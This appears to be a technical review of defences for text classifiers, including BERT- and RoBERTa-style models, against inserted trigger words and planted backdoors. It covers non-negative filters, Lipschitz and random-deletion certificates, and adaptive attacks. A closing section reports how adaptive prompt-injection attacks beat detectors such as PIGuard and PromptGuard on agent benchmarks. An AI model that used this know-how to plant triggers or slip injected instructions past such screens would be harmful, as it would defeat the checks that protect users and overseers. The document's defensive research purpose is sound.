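When a classifier takes votes from runs of three tokens, a lead of eight votes is safe against up to three adjacent inserted tokens, which can reduce the lead by at most seven. If the attacker can scatter the tokens, each can reduce the lead by five, so the same lead is safe against only one. A certificate therefore has to state whether the inserted tokens must be adjacent. Such a classifier also does worse on ordinary text, because it can't connect a "not" with a word ten tokens later.

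A developer can also limit a trigger's influence by pooling tokens with a median or trimmed mean instead of a mean. For example, suppose nine tokens have values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 on one coordinate, so that the mean and median are both 0.4. Inserting two tokens with values of −10 lowers the mean to −1.5 but the median only to 0.3. A trimmed mean that drops the two lowest and two highest values falls from 0.38 to 0.31.

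The amount of protection depends on the text. If four tokens have a value of −1 and five have +1, the same two insertions move the median from +1 to −1. The argument also assumes that an inserted token does not change the other tokens' values. In BERT, an inserted token changes all of them through attention before pooling, so taking the median of the final vectors does not guarantee protection.

### Classifiers in which added words cannot help the attacker

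Spammers want spam to pass for ordinary mail, and hardly anyone wants the reverse. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, take advantage of this. Their spam filter gives each word a weight $w_i$ that is zero or positive, sets $x_i$ to 1 if the word is present and 0 if it isn't, and flags a message when

$$\sum_i w_i x_i \geq |b|$$

Adding a word can never lower the sum, so any message that the filter flags stays flagged after any number of insertions. The proof doesn't need a limit on $k$ or $B$, and it holds however small the margin is.

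The non-negative filter was tested on two public email collections. An attacker who knew the weights of an ordinary classifier could get all the spam past it by adding seven words to each message in the 2006 collection, or four in the 2007 one. The non-negative filter stopped this attack completely, but it could not use words that suggest a message is harmless, and it did worse on untouched mail.

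| Collection | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, non-negative | Spam caught, ordinary | Spam caught, non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 96.5% | 82.6% | 99.3% | 82.0% |
| 2007 | 99.7% | 93.6% | 99.9% | 94.0% |

The guarantee covers only spam that the filter already catches. On the 2006 collection, the filter missed 18% of spam even without an attack. That is a high miss rate for a mail provider, although the ordinary filter caught no spam once the attacker added seven words.

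Fleshman and colleagues also applied the constraint to MalConv, a neural network that detects malware from a file's raw bytes. Appending bytes let 95.4% of malicious files evade the ordinary version and 0.6% evade the non-negative one. The second figure should have been zero, but MalConv pads every file to a fixed length and had learned to treat the padding as a weak sign of malware, probably because malicious files in the training data were shorter on average. The appended bytes replaced some of the padding and so removed evidence, and random bytes worked just as well.

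Text classifiers can lose the guarantee in similar ways:

- If the classifier cuts texts off at a fixed length, inserted words push real ones over the end.
- If it averages its evidence, harmless words dilute it. Three spam words with a weight of 1 average 0.3 in a ten-word message and 0.15 in a twenty-word one.
- If it looks for phrases, a word inserted in the middle of a phrase breaks it up.

*Mal2GCN* (2021) reports that other studies evaded the non-negative MalConv by appending bytes. That would be impossible if adding content could only raise the output of each step from the input to the score, so at least one step must not have met this condition. The malware detector proposed in *Mal2GCN* has two parts, and it became fully robust to added code only when both had non-negative weights.

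The method is poorly suited to classifiers with many classes, because an attacker who can't lower the correct class's logit can still shrink the margin by raising another class's logit. Fleshman and colleagues got some benefit on images by treating each class as a separate yes-or-no question, but they acknowledge that stronger attacks defeat this version.

### Why an ordinary transformer has no useful limit

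BERT has none of these restrictions. One inserted token can change every coordinate of every other token's vector, so $k$ is 768. The pooler just before the decision layer keeps each output coordinate between −1 and 1, so $B$ is 2. If no weight is larger than 0.05, the score can move by at most 768 × 0.05 × 2 ≈ 77. This limit is correct but useless because it lets every coordinate cross its whole range. It therefore allows any score the classifier could produce, so no margin can exceed it.

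A Lipschitz constant can also limit the movement. It is a number $K$ such that moving the input by a distance $\delta$ never moves the output by more than $K\delta$. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) cites a 2021 result by Kim and colleagues that a transformer has no finite Lipschitz constant.

A toy attention layer shows how this can happen. Each token is a single number, the match score of two tokens is their product, and each token contributes its own value to the mixture. Three tokens have the values 0, 10 and −10. The first matches all three equally, so its mixture is 0. If its value changes from 0 to 0.01, it matches the 10 slightly better than the −10, and the mixture becomes 0.67, which is 67 times the change in the token. If the other two tokens are 100 and −100, the same change moves the mixture to 57.5, which is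 5,750 times the change. Larger values make this ratio larger still, so no single $K$ bounds it for all inputs.

Trained models have a finite vocabulary and rescale their vectors between layers, which stops the values from growing indefinitely. A particular model therefore has a finite limit over the inputs it can receive, but that limit can still be far too large to certify anything.

### Certificates that keep the number of words fixed

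Some methods look for a limit around one text at a time. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, do this for convolutional and recurrent classifiers. They represent a text as a sequence of word vectors, choose a set of positions $I$ that may change, and hold the rest fixed. The maximal safe radius is the largest distance $\varepsilon$ for which

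$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{whenever} \quad \lVert x'_I - x_I \rVert \leq \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ x'_j = x_j \text{ for all } j \notin I$$

Computing the largest safe radius exactly is impractical for real networks, so researchers find a lower and an upper bound for it. Passing a whole range of vectors through the network, layer by layer, gives a radius that is certainly safe. Searching for word replacements that flip the decision gives a radius that is too large.

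For some film reviews, a convolutional classifier's safe radius around a word was greater than the diameter of the embedding space, which is the largest distance a word's vector could move. This proves that replacing that word with any other would not change the decision.

A certificate that allows a change at one position and assumes the others stay the same doesn't cover the insertion of even one word, because the words after it shift. Putting "honestly" in front of a ten-word review moves every original word by one position, so eleven positions change. A certificate that allowed every position to take any value would cover insertions, but only a classifier that always gives the same answer could meet its conditions. The exception is a word added at the end of a short, padded text. It replaces a single padding vector, so a certificate for that position would cover it.

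Interval bound propagation tracks the lowest and highest value each number in a network can take. It has the same problem because it needs an input of fixed length. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that it works poorly even when characters are only replaced. If any one character may change, every position needs a range wide enough for any character, and together those ranges allow every possible text of that length.

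### A certificate for inserted characters

LipsLev, the method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, measures how far apart two texts are by their Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, also treats this distance as a sound basis for Lipschitz constants on text, where the usual definition for vectors of real numbers doesn't directly apply.

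LipsLev covers convolutional networks that read a text character by character and add up the results over all positions. For a network with one convolutional layer, they prove that a single edit moves the margin between classes $y$ and $j$ by at most

$$G = \lVert w_y - w_j \rVert \cdot M(K) \cdot M(E)$$

$M(E)$ limits how much one edit can change the input. An insertion adds one character's vector and a replacement swaps one vector for another, so $M(E)$ is the length of the longest vector or the largest distance between two vectors, whichever is greater. The convolutional layer slides a window along the text, and an edited character appears once at each position in the window, so $M(K)$ adds up the sizes of the weight matrices for every position. The remaining factor converts the result into a change in the margin.

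If $M(E)$ is 1, $M(K)$ is 0.5 and the weight difference has a size of 2, then $G$ is 1. A text with a margin of 2.6 has a certified radius of

$$\left\lfloor \frac{m}{G} \right\rfloor = \left\lfloor \frac{2.6}{1} \right\rfloor = 2$$

Ordinary training produces a $G$ that is far too large. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, $G$ ranged from 129 to 2,850 depending on the vector norm, and no text received a certificate. LipsLev therefore divides each layer's output by that layer's own limit during training, which keeps $G$ at or below 1. This reduced clean accuracy on held-out SST-2 sentences from 86–89% to 63–67%.

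For each dataset, the table gives the results for the version that certified the most texts at one edit. Every possible single edit was also tried, which shows how many texts are really safe. Doing the same for two edits would take too long, so there the certified share is compared with the share that survived a strong attack.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Safe at one edit | Certified at one edit | Survived attack at two edits | Certified at two edits |
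|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.80% | 62.07% | 38.80% | 46.47% | 13.93% |
| SST-2 (review sentences) | 69.69% | 45.22% | 18.69% | 26.11% | 1.83% |
| IMDB (full reviews) | 74.57% | 67.43% | 31.37% | 59.77% | 5.90% |
| Fake-News | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 79.33% | 75.33% |

The certificates miss many safe texts, including more than a third of the safe texts on AG-News, but they are much faster than an exhaustive check. Checking every possible single edit could involve 85,686 variants of one AG-News text and took 29 seconds on average, while LipsLev runs the model once and takes about a hundredth of a second.

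These figures look worse beside those of a classifier that always gives the same answer, whose certified accuracy equals its clean accuracy at any radius. On SST-2 that is 55.7%, three times what LipsLev certified at one edit. Abad Rocamora and colleagues got a similar result when they penalised a large $G$ instead of dividing by it. With the strongest penalty, certified accuracy was 55.7% but clean accuracy was only 56.2%, because the classifier had become almost constant. Of the four datasets, only Fake-News combines high clean accuracy with high certified accuracy, and its figures come from just 50 texts.

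The unit of distance also matters, because inserting a five-letter word and a space takes six character edits. Any text certified for six edits is also certified for two, so this classifier can be certified against such an insertion on at most 13.93% of AG-News texts. The proof doesn't require the units to be characters, and in a word-level version the same insertion would be one edit. But that version would have to keep $M(E)$ small across a whole vocabulary, and the experiments don't include one.

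This method still does not work for transformers. Their attention layers have no bounded constant, and changing one character can make their tokenisers split the surrounding text into different tokens. Certificates based on random deletion avoid both problems by treating the model as a black box, but they hold only with high probability.

### A bound for texts split in different ways

*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound for a transformer, but against a different attack. A tokeniser normally turns "revolution" into one token, but the pieces "re", "v", "ol" and "ution" spell the same word. An attacker who controls the tokens can leave the text unchanged and search for a split that makes the model answer wrongly. The defence fine-tunes the model on randomly chosen splits.

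The bound applies to a transformer with one layer, embeddings of limited size, and activation functions that never enlarge a difference. The proof has three steps:

1. Write the text as a table with one column per token, each containing a single 1. Replacing a token changes its column by a distance of $\sqrt{2}$, so replacing $k$ tokens changes the table by at most $\sqrt{2k}$.
2. The embedding matrix $W$ multiplies this distance by at most $\lVert W \rVert$.
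3. The rest of the model multiplies it by at most a constant that depends on the size of its weights.

The output therefore moves by no more than

$$\gamma = \sqrt{2}\,\lVert W \rVert \left(\frac{d}{d-1}\right)^2 C_1 C_2 \sqrt{k}$$

where $d$ is the number of hidden dimensions, $C_1$ covers attention and $C_2$ covers the layers after it. Because of the square root, four changed tokens give a limit only twice as high as one.

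The theorem as stated leaves the length of the text out of $C_1$, but the proof includes it. For a text of 128 tokens with one token changed, 768 hidden dimensions, 12 attention heads and weight matrices that all have a norm of 1, the formula in the theorem gives a limit of about 18. Including the length raises the limit to about 640. If each of BERT's 12 layers multiplied distances by a constant similar to this larger one, the combined limit would have more than 30 digits.

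A more basic problem is that the first step compares two tables with the same number of columns, but splitting a token adds columns and shifts all the later ones. One early split can therefore change nearly every column, just as one inserted word changes nearly every position in La Malfa and colleagues' setting. The proof as written covers replacements in a fixed-length sequence, not re-splitting or insertion.

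Steger and colleagues don't compare their limit with any margins or report a certified accuracy. Their formula depends on training only through the size of the weights, so it doesn't show that training with random splits makes a model safer. The evidence for that comes from an experiment in which they fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters to answer questions about the letters in words. After ordinary fine-tuning, an attack that searched for bad splits cut the model's accuracy from 94% to 6.1%. After fine-tuning with random splits, accuracy under the same attack was 69.6%. The attack improved one split step by step and stopped when it found no better one nearby, so a more thorough search might lower that figure.

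## What does deleting tokens at random prove about inserted triggers?

Random deletion gives a certificate that also works for transformers. If a system deletes most of the tokens before the classifier runs, it usually deletes a short trigger too, and we can calculate how often this happens without knowing anything about the model.

The method is a form of randomised smoothing, which replaces a classifier's single answer with a vote over many randomly altered copies of the input. It works as follows:

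1. Copy the text and delete each token independently with probability $p$, keeping the rest in order.
2. Run the classifier, known as the base classifier, on what is left.
3. Repeat with fresh deletions, typically a thousand times or more.
4. Take each class's share of the votes as its score and choose the class with the highest.

With $p = 0.5$, one copy of "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" might read "plot thin the superb" and another "is but acting is".

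### Why six inserted tokens cannot change the vote

Suppose that the correct class gets a share $\mu$ of the votes on a clean text, and an attacker inserts $r$ tokens. Deletion removes all $r$ of them from a copy with probability $p^r$. Each original token in such a copy has still faced deletion with probability $p$, so these copies have exactly the same distribution as copies of the clean text. Among them, the correct class keeps its share $\mu$. At worst it loses every vote in the other copies, so its new share $\mu'$ satisfies

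$$\mu' \geq p^r \mu$$

With two classes, the decision stands as long as $p^r\mu$ is above 0.5. If $p = 0.9$ and $\mu = 0.99$, six inserted tokens leave the correct class at least 0.531 × 0.99 = 0.526 of the votes. With seven, this lower bound falls to 0.478 × 0.99 = 0.474, so the certified radius is six. The tokens can be adjacent or scattered, because the bound doesn't depend on their positions.

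With more classes, a rival that starts with a share $\mu_2$ might pick up every lost vote. The correct class is then safe if

$$p^r(1 + \mu - \mu_2) > 1$$

The table shows how the two-class radius depends on the deletion rate and the clean vote share.

| Deletion rate | Tokens left of 200, on average | Radius at a share of 0.6 | At 0.8 | At 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 90% | 20 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
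| 95% | 10 | 3 | 9 | 13 |
| 99% | 2 | 18 | 46 | 67 |

At a deletion rate of 90%, even a unanimous vote certifies against at most six inserted tokens, because seven would all disappear from fewer than half the copies. Certifying against longer triggers by majority vote requires deleting more of the text.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) proved this result in *RS-Del*, along with limits for attackers who delete or replace tokens. If the attacker replaces $r$ tokens, the guaranteed share is $\mu - 1 + p^r$, because in the worst case every lost vote was a correct one. In the example, this formula also gives a radius of six. With a clean vote share of 0.8, the radius is three for replacements and four for insertions.

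The list of formulas is easy to misread because it counts the edits that turn the other text back into the certified one. A trigger inserted into clean text therefore falls under the row for deletions. Using the row for insertions by mistake would give 37 tokens in the example instead of six.

Suppose a text may already contain a trigger, and 99% of its copies, each with tokens deleted at random, vote for one class. If 37 of the text's tokens were inserted, about 2% of the copies would have lost all of them. At most 1% of all copies vote for the other class, so more than half of that 2% must vote with the majority. Because these copies contain only original tokens, the text would have received the same answer before the insertion. A trigger of up to 37 tokens therefore can't be the reason for this answer. For clean texts, we only know that inserting up to six tokens can't change the vote.

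### What sampling adds

A text of 200 tokens has $2^{200}$ possible deletion patterns, so nobody can compute the exact vote share. Huang and colleagues use 1,000 copies to choose the class and 4,000 new ones to find a lower confidence bound on its share. They use that bound in place of $\mu$ in the formula.

If 3,960 of the 4,000 copies vote for the class, the 95% lower bound is about 0.987, and the radius remains six. If only 20 copies vote and all agree, the bound is $0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.86$, and the radius falls to five. At higher deletion rates, a small change in the vote share changes the radius by more tokens.

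The 95% confidence level applies to each text separately, so out of 1,000 certified texts, about 50 could have a bound above the true share. Some of those certificates may still be correct, because the true share may be high enough for the stated radius.

The certificate also applies to the exact vote, but the deployed system estimates that vote from a sample of copies each time it classifies a text. In the worst case, six inserted tokens leave the correct class with 52.6% of the votes. A sample of 1,000 copies would then give the wrong majority about 5% of the time, and a sample of 100 about 30% of the time. A system needs more than 1,000 copies to keep its answer reliably at the edge of the certified radius.

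### Why the proof covers planted triggers

The derivation doesn't depend on how the base classifier works or how its developer trained it, so the classifier can be a transformer and can contain a backdoor. If an untriggered text gets 99% of the votes from a tampered classifier at a deletion rate of 90%, no planted trigger of up to six inserted tokens can change the answer, even if the defender doesn't know the trigger exists.

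The classifier has to always give the same answer to the same copy. The defence described earlier, which adjusts a prefix to each batch of texts, doesn't meet this requirement because a triggered batch would change the classifier itself. Tokens also have to be deleted before any step that shortens the text, or the copies without the trigger may no longer match those of the clean text.

A planted one-word trigger can come very close to the worst case. Suppose a tampered classifier gives the attacker's label whenever the word is present, and the attacker inserts it seven times. At a deletion rate of 90%, at least one copy survives in 52% of the votes, so the attack succeeds. A trigger that requires three particular words is far weaker, because all three survive in just 0.1% of the votes. The certificate is calculated as if any one surviving word were enough, so it can greatly understate the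 protection against three-word triggers.

The proof gives less protection, or none, against triggers that aren't insertions. A ten-word trigger sentence is outside the radius in the example, and a rewrite in a different style may change most of the text. The proof also starts from the classifier's vote on the clean text, whether or not that vote is correct, so the certificate doesn't correct errors on ordinary texts caused by poisoned training data.

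### Results on malware

Huang and colleagues first tested random deletion, which they called RS-Del, on the MalConv malware detector. They trained it on files with bytes deleted, because a classifier trained only on whole inputs usually performs badly on fragments. The table gives results for one collection, Sleipnir2, on which the undefended detector was 98.9% accurate. The radii count byte insertions, deletions and replacements.

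| Deletion rate | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes |
| 95% | 97.8% | 13 bytes |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |

The highest possible radius at 99.5% is 138 bytes, and the confidence bound lowers it to 137 even if all 4,000 copies agree. The vote was therefore unanimous or nearly so for at least half the files.

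A median radius can include files that the system certifies with the wrong label. Certified accuracy avoids this by counting only correct answers. If $D$ is the test set, $f$ the voting system and $R(x)$ the certified radius of $x$, then

$$\text{CertAcc}(r) = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in D : f(x) = y,\ R(x) \geq r\}|}{|D|}$$

At a deletion rate of 99.5%, certified accuracy was 91% at a radius of 128 bytes. Checking every file within that distance of one file would take more than $10^{308}$ runs of the detector, while the vote takes 5,000.

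Surprisingly, a detector can still work after random deletion removes 199 of every 200 bytes. This may be because executable files are long (137 bytes was about 0.06% of the file in the median case) and because, as Huang and colleagues suggest, clues such as file size and byte frequencies survive deletion. The benign files in Sleipnir2 also came from a single Windows installation, which may have made them easy to recognise. On VTFeed, a larger collection from a commercial threat feed, a 99% deletion rate cut accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.

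A defender concerned mainly with attacks in one direction can get a larger radius against them by changing how many votes a class needs. Huang and colleagues flagged a file when just 5% of its copies looked malicious, and made the base detector stricter to keep false alarms at 0.5%. The median radius rose from 137 to 578 bytes for malicious files and fell to 10 bytes for harmless ones, while the share of missed malware hardly changed (6.8% before, 6.6% after). In the earlier text example, the same rule would protect a flagged text against 28 inserted tokens instead of six, but would leave a harmless text with no guarantee against even one.

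Most published attacks still exceed these limits. A radius of 128 bytes is larger than the median number of edits in two attacks on file headers, but other attacks change tens of thousands or millions of bytes.

### Results on text

In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) extended the certificate to more than two classes and applied it to text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on texts with whole words deleted at rates of 80%, 90% and 95%. The table gives the results they highlight for each dataset.

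| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy, no defence | Deletion rate | Accuracy, voting | Median radius | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 38 | 94.84% | 80% | 93.33% | 2 | 3 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 231 | 93.47% | 90% | 88.26% | 2 | 6 |
| Spam-assassin (email) | 228 | 98.02% | 90% | 97.81% | 6 | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 99.16% | 90% | 98.28% | 6 | 6 |
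| SatNews (satirical news) | 385 | 94.22% | 95% | 92.07% | 8 | 13 |

The radii again cover all three kinds of edit. If the attacker can only insert words, the vote share that gives a radius of two on a two-class dataset such as IMDB is enough to cover three or four insertions.

Deleting tokens at random lowers accuracy much more on IMDB film reviews than on the spam dataset, although the texts are about the same length. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because an advertisement contains many words that identify it as spam, and a random tenth of them is usually enough, while the verdict of a film review may depend on one or two words.

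These certificates are still much stronger than LipsLev's on the same reviews. LipsLev could certify few of the reviews against even two character edits, whereas the median radius here is two whole words. Some of the difference must come from RoBERTa, which is a much better classifier than the small convolutional networks that LipsLev requires. These certificates also hold with only 95% confidence, while LipsLev's are certain.

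Edits are counted in words separated by spaces, so inserting a long string without spaces counts as only one edit, even if RoBERTa's tokeniser splits it into 20 tokens. Attaching the string to an existing word counts as one replacement.

A defense with a weaker certificate can resist attacks better in practice. Huang and colleagues compared CERT-ED with RanMASK, which replaces random words with a blank marker instead of deleting them. RanMASK's certificate covers only replaced words, so it no longer holds after a single insertion. But under an attack that inserts words into IMDB reviews, RanMASK's accuracy was 81.9% and CERT-ED's was 71.1% (the undefended model's was 28.1%). RanMASK also did slightly better on AG-News, with 79.6% against 78.1%.

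Speed may be part of the explanation. Each attack had a ten-minute limit and counted as a failure if it ran out of time. CERT-ED is about three times as fast as RanMASK, so attackers could make more attempts against it. In a second attack on AG-News, they averaged 8,891 queries against CERT-ED and 4,253 against RanMASK. A fair comparison would give both systems the same number of queries.

### Deleting more of longer texts

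A fixed deletion rate suits only some lengths. At 90%, a 100-word review keeps ten words and a 1,000-word review keeps 100, which is more than the classifier probably needs. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, let the rate rise with the number of words $n$:

$$p(n) = \max\left(p_{\min},\ 1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)$$

$k$ is the number of words that the minimum deletion rate would leave in a text of average length. For IMDB with a minimum rate of 90%, $k$ is 23. A 1,000-word review then has a deletion rate of 97.7% and keeps about 23 words. With a fixed rate of 97.7%, majority vote could certify up to 29 insertions, compared with six at 90%.

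The simple proof no longer works, because inserting words changes the deletion rate. With six more words, the rate for the long review rises from 97.70% to 97.71%, so the distribution of copies that lose all six differs slightly from that of copies of the clean text. Copies that keep many words become slightly rarer. The new proof recalculates the smallest share of votes the correct class could have in the worst case, where its votes come from those copies. Certification then checks one edit, two edits and so on, stopping when a rival class could win.

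Huang and colleagues report that the mean certified radius rose by more than 50% on average across four datasets, and that the median number of texts inside a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. An increase of 30 orders amounts to only four or five more edited words. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 words and a few hundred positions, each additional edit multiplies the number of texts by roughly ten million, and CERT-ED's figures for long texts work out at six or seven orders of magnitude per edit.

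The gain was smaller on Yelp reviews, where the classifier predicts a rating from one to five stars. The mean radius, counting misclassified reviews as zero, rose from 0.75 words with CERT-ED to 0.99 with AdaptDel. AdaptDel's accuracy was 56.98%, compared with 58.57% for CERT-ED and 69.25% for the undefended model. A second version, AdaptDel+, chooses how many words to keep for each range of lengths by testing on the training data. Its mean radius on Yelp was only 0.77 words, though it was better than AdaptDel at certifying larger regions on some other datasets.

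### Erasing and partitioning

A procedure called erase-and-check removes tokens systematically instead of at random. It erases every possible run of up to $d$ tokens in turn, runs the filter on each shortened version and on the full text, and flags the text if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker has inserted a run of at most $d$ tokens, one of these versions is the original text. A harmful text that the filter catches without the trigger is therefore certain to be flagged with it.

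For a text of 200 tokens and runs of up to six, the filter has to check 1,186 versions, fewer than the 5,000 copies that a random-deletion certificate uses. If the six tokens can be scattered, it has to check about 85 billion. The guarantee applies only to flagged texts, and every extra version adds another chance of a false alarm. With 1,186 versions, a filter that wrongly flags one version in 1,000 would flag about 69% of harmless texts if its errors were independent. The filter will mostly give nearly identical versions the same answer, so the real figure should be much lower, but a developer needs to measure it.

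TextGuard gives each of its classifiers a different part of the vocabulary. Repeating a trigger word doesn't help an attacker, because every copy goes to the same classifier. The one-word trigger that beat random deletion when repeated seven times could change only one of TextGuard's votes. TextGuard splits the vocabulary the same way during training, so most classifiers never see a planted trigger, although they may still learn from the wrong labels attached to it. The drawback is that no classifier sees words from different parts of the vocabulary together.

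### What a vote over fragments can miss

Random deletion also separates words that belong together. At a deletion rate of 90%, "not" disappears from nine tenths of the copies that still contain "good". If a review's verdict depends on the phrase "not good", the base classifier will read most of those copies as praise. The vote might be 95% favourable, and the system would certify the wrong answer against six insertions. A high vote share shows that the base classifier answers consistently across fragments, but those fragments may all lack the same necessary information.

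Very short texts can lose all their words. A ten-word sentence is empty in 35% of the copies, and the classifier has to give every empty copy the same label. The other class can therefore get at most 65% of the votes, so a ten-word sentence in that class has a radius of at most two insertions, however clear it is.

The certificate applies only to the voting system, and the base classifier on its own is as vulnerable as before. A developer who certifies the vote but deploys a single run of the classifier to save time has no guarantee. At a deletion rate of 95%, certifying the 13,904 test files in Sleipnir2 took 65 hours, while the undefended detector classified them in five minutes. The code was unoptimised, but several thousand runs per input will always take a lot of computation.

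Some inserted words should change a classifier's label. Adding "not" to "The film was good" reverses its meaning, yet a certificate of radius one requires both versions to get the same label. Huang and colleagues make the same point about replacing words, using "He likes cat" and "He hates cat". In sentiment classification, a larger radius can therefore mean more certified mistakes. Certificates suit spam detection better, because six extra words rarely turn an advertisement into ordinary mail.

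## Do the results survive an attacker who knows the defence?

Most defences have no certificate, so testers attack them and count the failures. A fixed test set contains attacks prepared without reference to the defence, whereas adaptive attacks are designed to defeat it. Some adaptive attackers can read the defence's code and weights, while others can only submit texts, see which ones work and revise them.

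Either way, a test tries only some of the triggers that the threat model allows. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of allowed triggers and $\mathcal{T}_0$ the set that the tester tries, then

$$\max_{t \in \mathcal{T}_0} \text{ASR}(t) \ \leq\ \max_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \text{ASR}(t)$$

Sampling error aside, the measured attack success rate is a lower bound on what the best attacker achieves. A high rate therefore proves that the classifier is weak, but a low rate may only mean that the attacker's search was weak.

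### One classifier, five searches

*Universal Adversarial Triggers* shows the size of the gap by testing several ways of choosing three words to put in front of film-review sentences, all against the same undefended classifier.

| How the words were chosen | Accuracy on positive reviews |
|---|---|
| No trigger | 91.0% |
| Simple gradient search | 68.0% |
| Frequent words from negative reviews | 38.1% |
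| Best of many random choices | 11.3% |
| Wallace and colleagues' gradient search | 8.6% |
| Wider gradient search, limited to fairly fluent phrases | about 4% |

A tester who stopped at the simple gradient search would have reported a fairly robust classifier. The last row is the most instructive. Fluent phrases are a subset of all phrases, so the best fluent trigger can't be stronger than the best trigger overall. The unrestricted search must have missed something at least as strong as the fluent one. (Many of the words in these triggers were openly negative, so not every changed answer is a clear mistake.)

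### Defences that hide the gradient

Searches like the one by Wallace and colleagues use the gradient, which estimates how the score would change if a token's vector moved slightly. A defence can make that estimate useless without making the classifier any safer. Suppose a defence rounds every hidden value to the nearest whole number. Both 1.1 and 1.1001 become 1, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show which tokens to try. But a trigger that moves the value from 1.1 to −0.9 still changes the rounded value from 1 to −1, which can flip the decision as before.

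*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises the history of this problem in image classification. Researchers reported that many defences were highly robust against fixed attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke those defences by adapting the attacks. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more whose developers had already run adaptive attacks, so an adaptive test is evidently not enough if the attack is poor.

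A simple way to check whether a defence is hiding the gradient is to compare a gradient search with random choices. On an ordinary classifier, the gradient search should do better, as it did in the trigger study, where Wallace and colleagues' search cut accuracy on negative reviews to 9.3% and the best random choice cut it to 20.3%. If random choices do better once a defence is in place, the defence is probably hiding the gradient.

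### Fine-tuning on triggers

The trigger study, posted in May 2026, also tests a defence. After every round of training, the defence ran a new search and added the triggers it found to the texts for the next round, whereas the image defence in the first section used a fixed set of perturbations. The 100 rounds took about two hours in total.

| Training texts | Accuracy on untouched negative reviews | With a trigger |
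|---|---|---|
| Original only | 82.5% | 3.0% |
| Original, plus triggers added to 60% | 78.7% | 32.9% |
| Original, plus triggers added to all | 78.0% | 32.9% |
| Texts with triggers only | 83.9% | 48.8% |

The abstract gives the gain as 12% to 48%, but the 12% seems to come from a different experiment, which used the fluent triggers. If a trigger never corrects a mistake, the table implies that the attack success rate fell from 96% to 42% in the best version. That is a real improvement, but a trigger that flips 42% of correct decisions is still a serious problem.

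Wallace and colleagues' search produced the triggers used to measure the gain. The paper implies but does not state that this search was run again on the final model. If it wasn't, the model may simply have learned to resist the old triggers. Even a new search would be the same kind of attack the model was trained against, and the paper reports no other kind for this defence.

The triggers were also at the start of the text in both training and testing. The model could have learned to give little weight to the opening words, which would barely reduce its accuracy on ordinary reviews but wouldn't help if the attacker put the trigger in the middle. We don't know whether this happened, because the study didn't test triggers in other positions. It also reports no results for positive reviews after the training.

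Accuracy under attack fluctuated a lot from round to round. Some of that may be due to changes in the model and some to luck in the search. Suppose five searches against the same final model leave it with accuracies of 49%, 44%, 52%, 38% and 47%. The figure to report is 38%, since an attacker would use the trigger that lowers accuracy the most.

### Fixed and adaptive tests of prompt-injection defences

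Recent work on prompt injection has much more data on adaptive attacks. Some defences are classifiers that screen text before a language model reads it. The attacker usually rewords a malicious instruction instead of inserting a trigger token, so the rates don't apply to triggers, but the gap between fixed and adaptive tests is still informative.

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven defences, including the classifiers PromptGuard and PIGuard. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a language model carries out tasks with tools such as a banking app, and some of the data it reads contains hidden instructions. For each defence, they compared the success rate of the best fixed attack with that of the best of six adaptive attacks. Averaged across the defences, the rate was 21.7% for fixed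 attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones with Qwen3-4B, and 11.5 points higher for adaptive attacks with Llama 3.1 8B.

In this comparison, He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive attacks on only 40, because adaptive attacks are resource-intensive. They call those 40 a vulnerable subset. If those cases were easier to attack than the rest, part of the increase comes from the choice of cases. In the extreme, an attack that worked on those 40 and nothing else would score 100% on the subset and 9.5% on the full 420. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would have shown how much of the increase came from this choice.

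Ma and colleagues used 389 cases from the same benchmark. Their attacker saw only how often each version of an injection worked, didn't know which defence was in use, and could make six revisions per target. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) covered 1,700 texts in 13 datasets, including question answering, summaries and code, and its attacker could see whether the defence had blocked a text. The table gives Ma and colleagues' results for GPT-4o-mini and *PIArena*'s results for Qwen3-4B. The ranges cover two fixed attacks.

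| Defence | Type | Tested by | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Classifier | Ma and colleagues | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Classifier | Ma and colleagues | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Language model that deletes instructions | Ma and colleagues | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits on the agent's actions | Ma and colleagues | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | Geng and colleagues | 22–27% | 79% |
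| PromptGuard | Classifier | Geng and colleagues | 25–30% | 92% |
| DataSentinel | Language model trained as a detector | Geng and colleagues | 12–26% | 45% |

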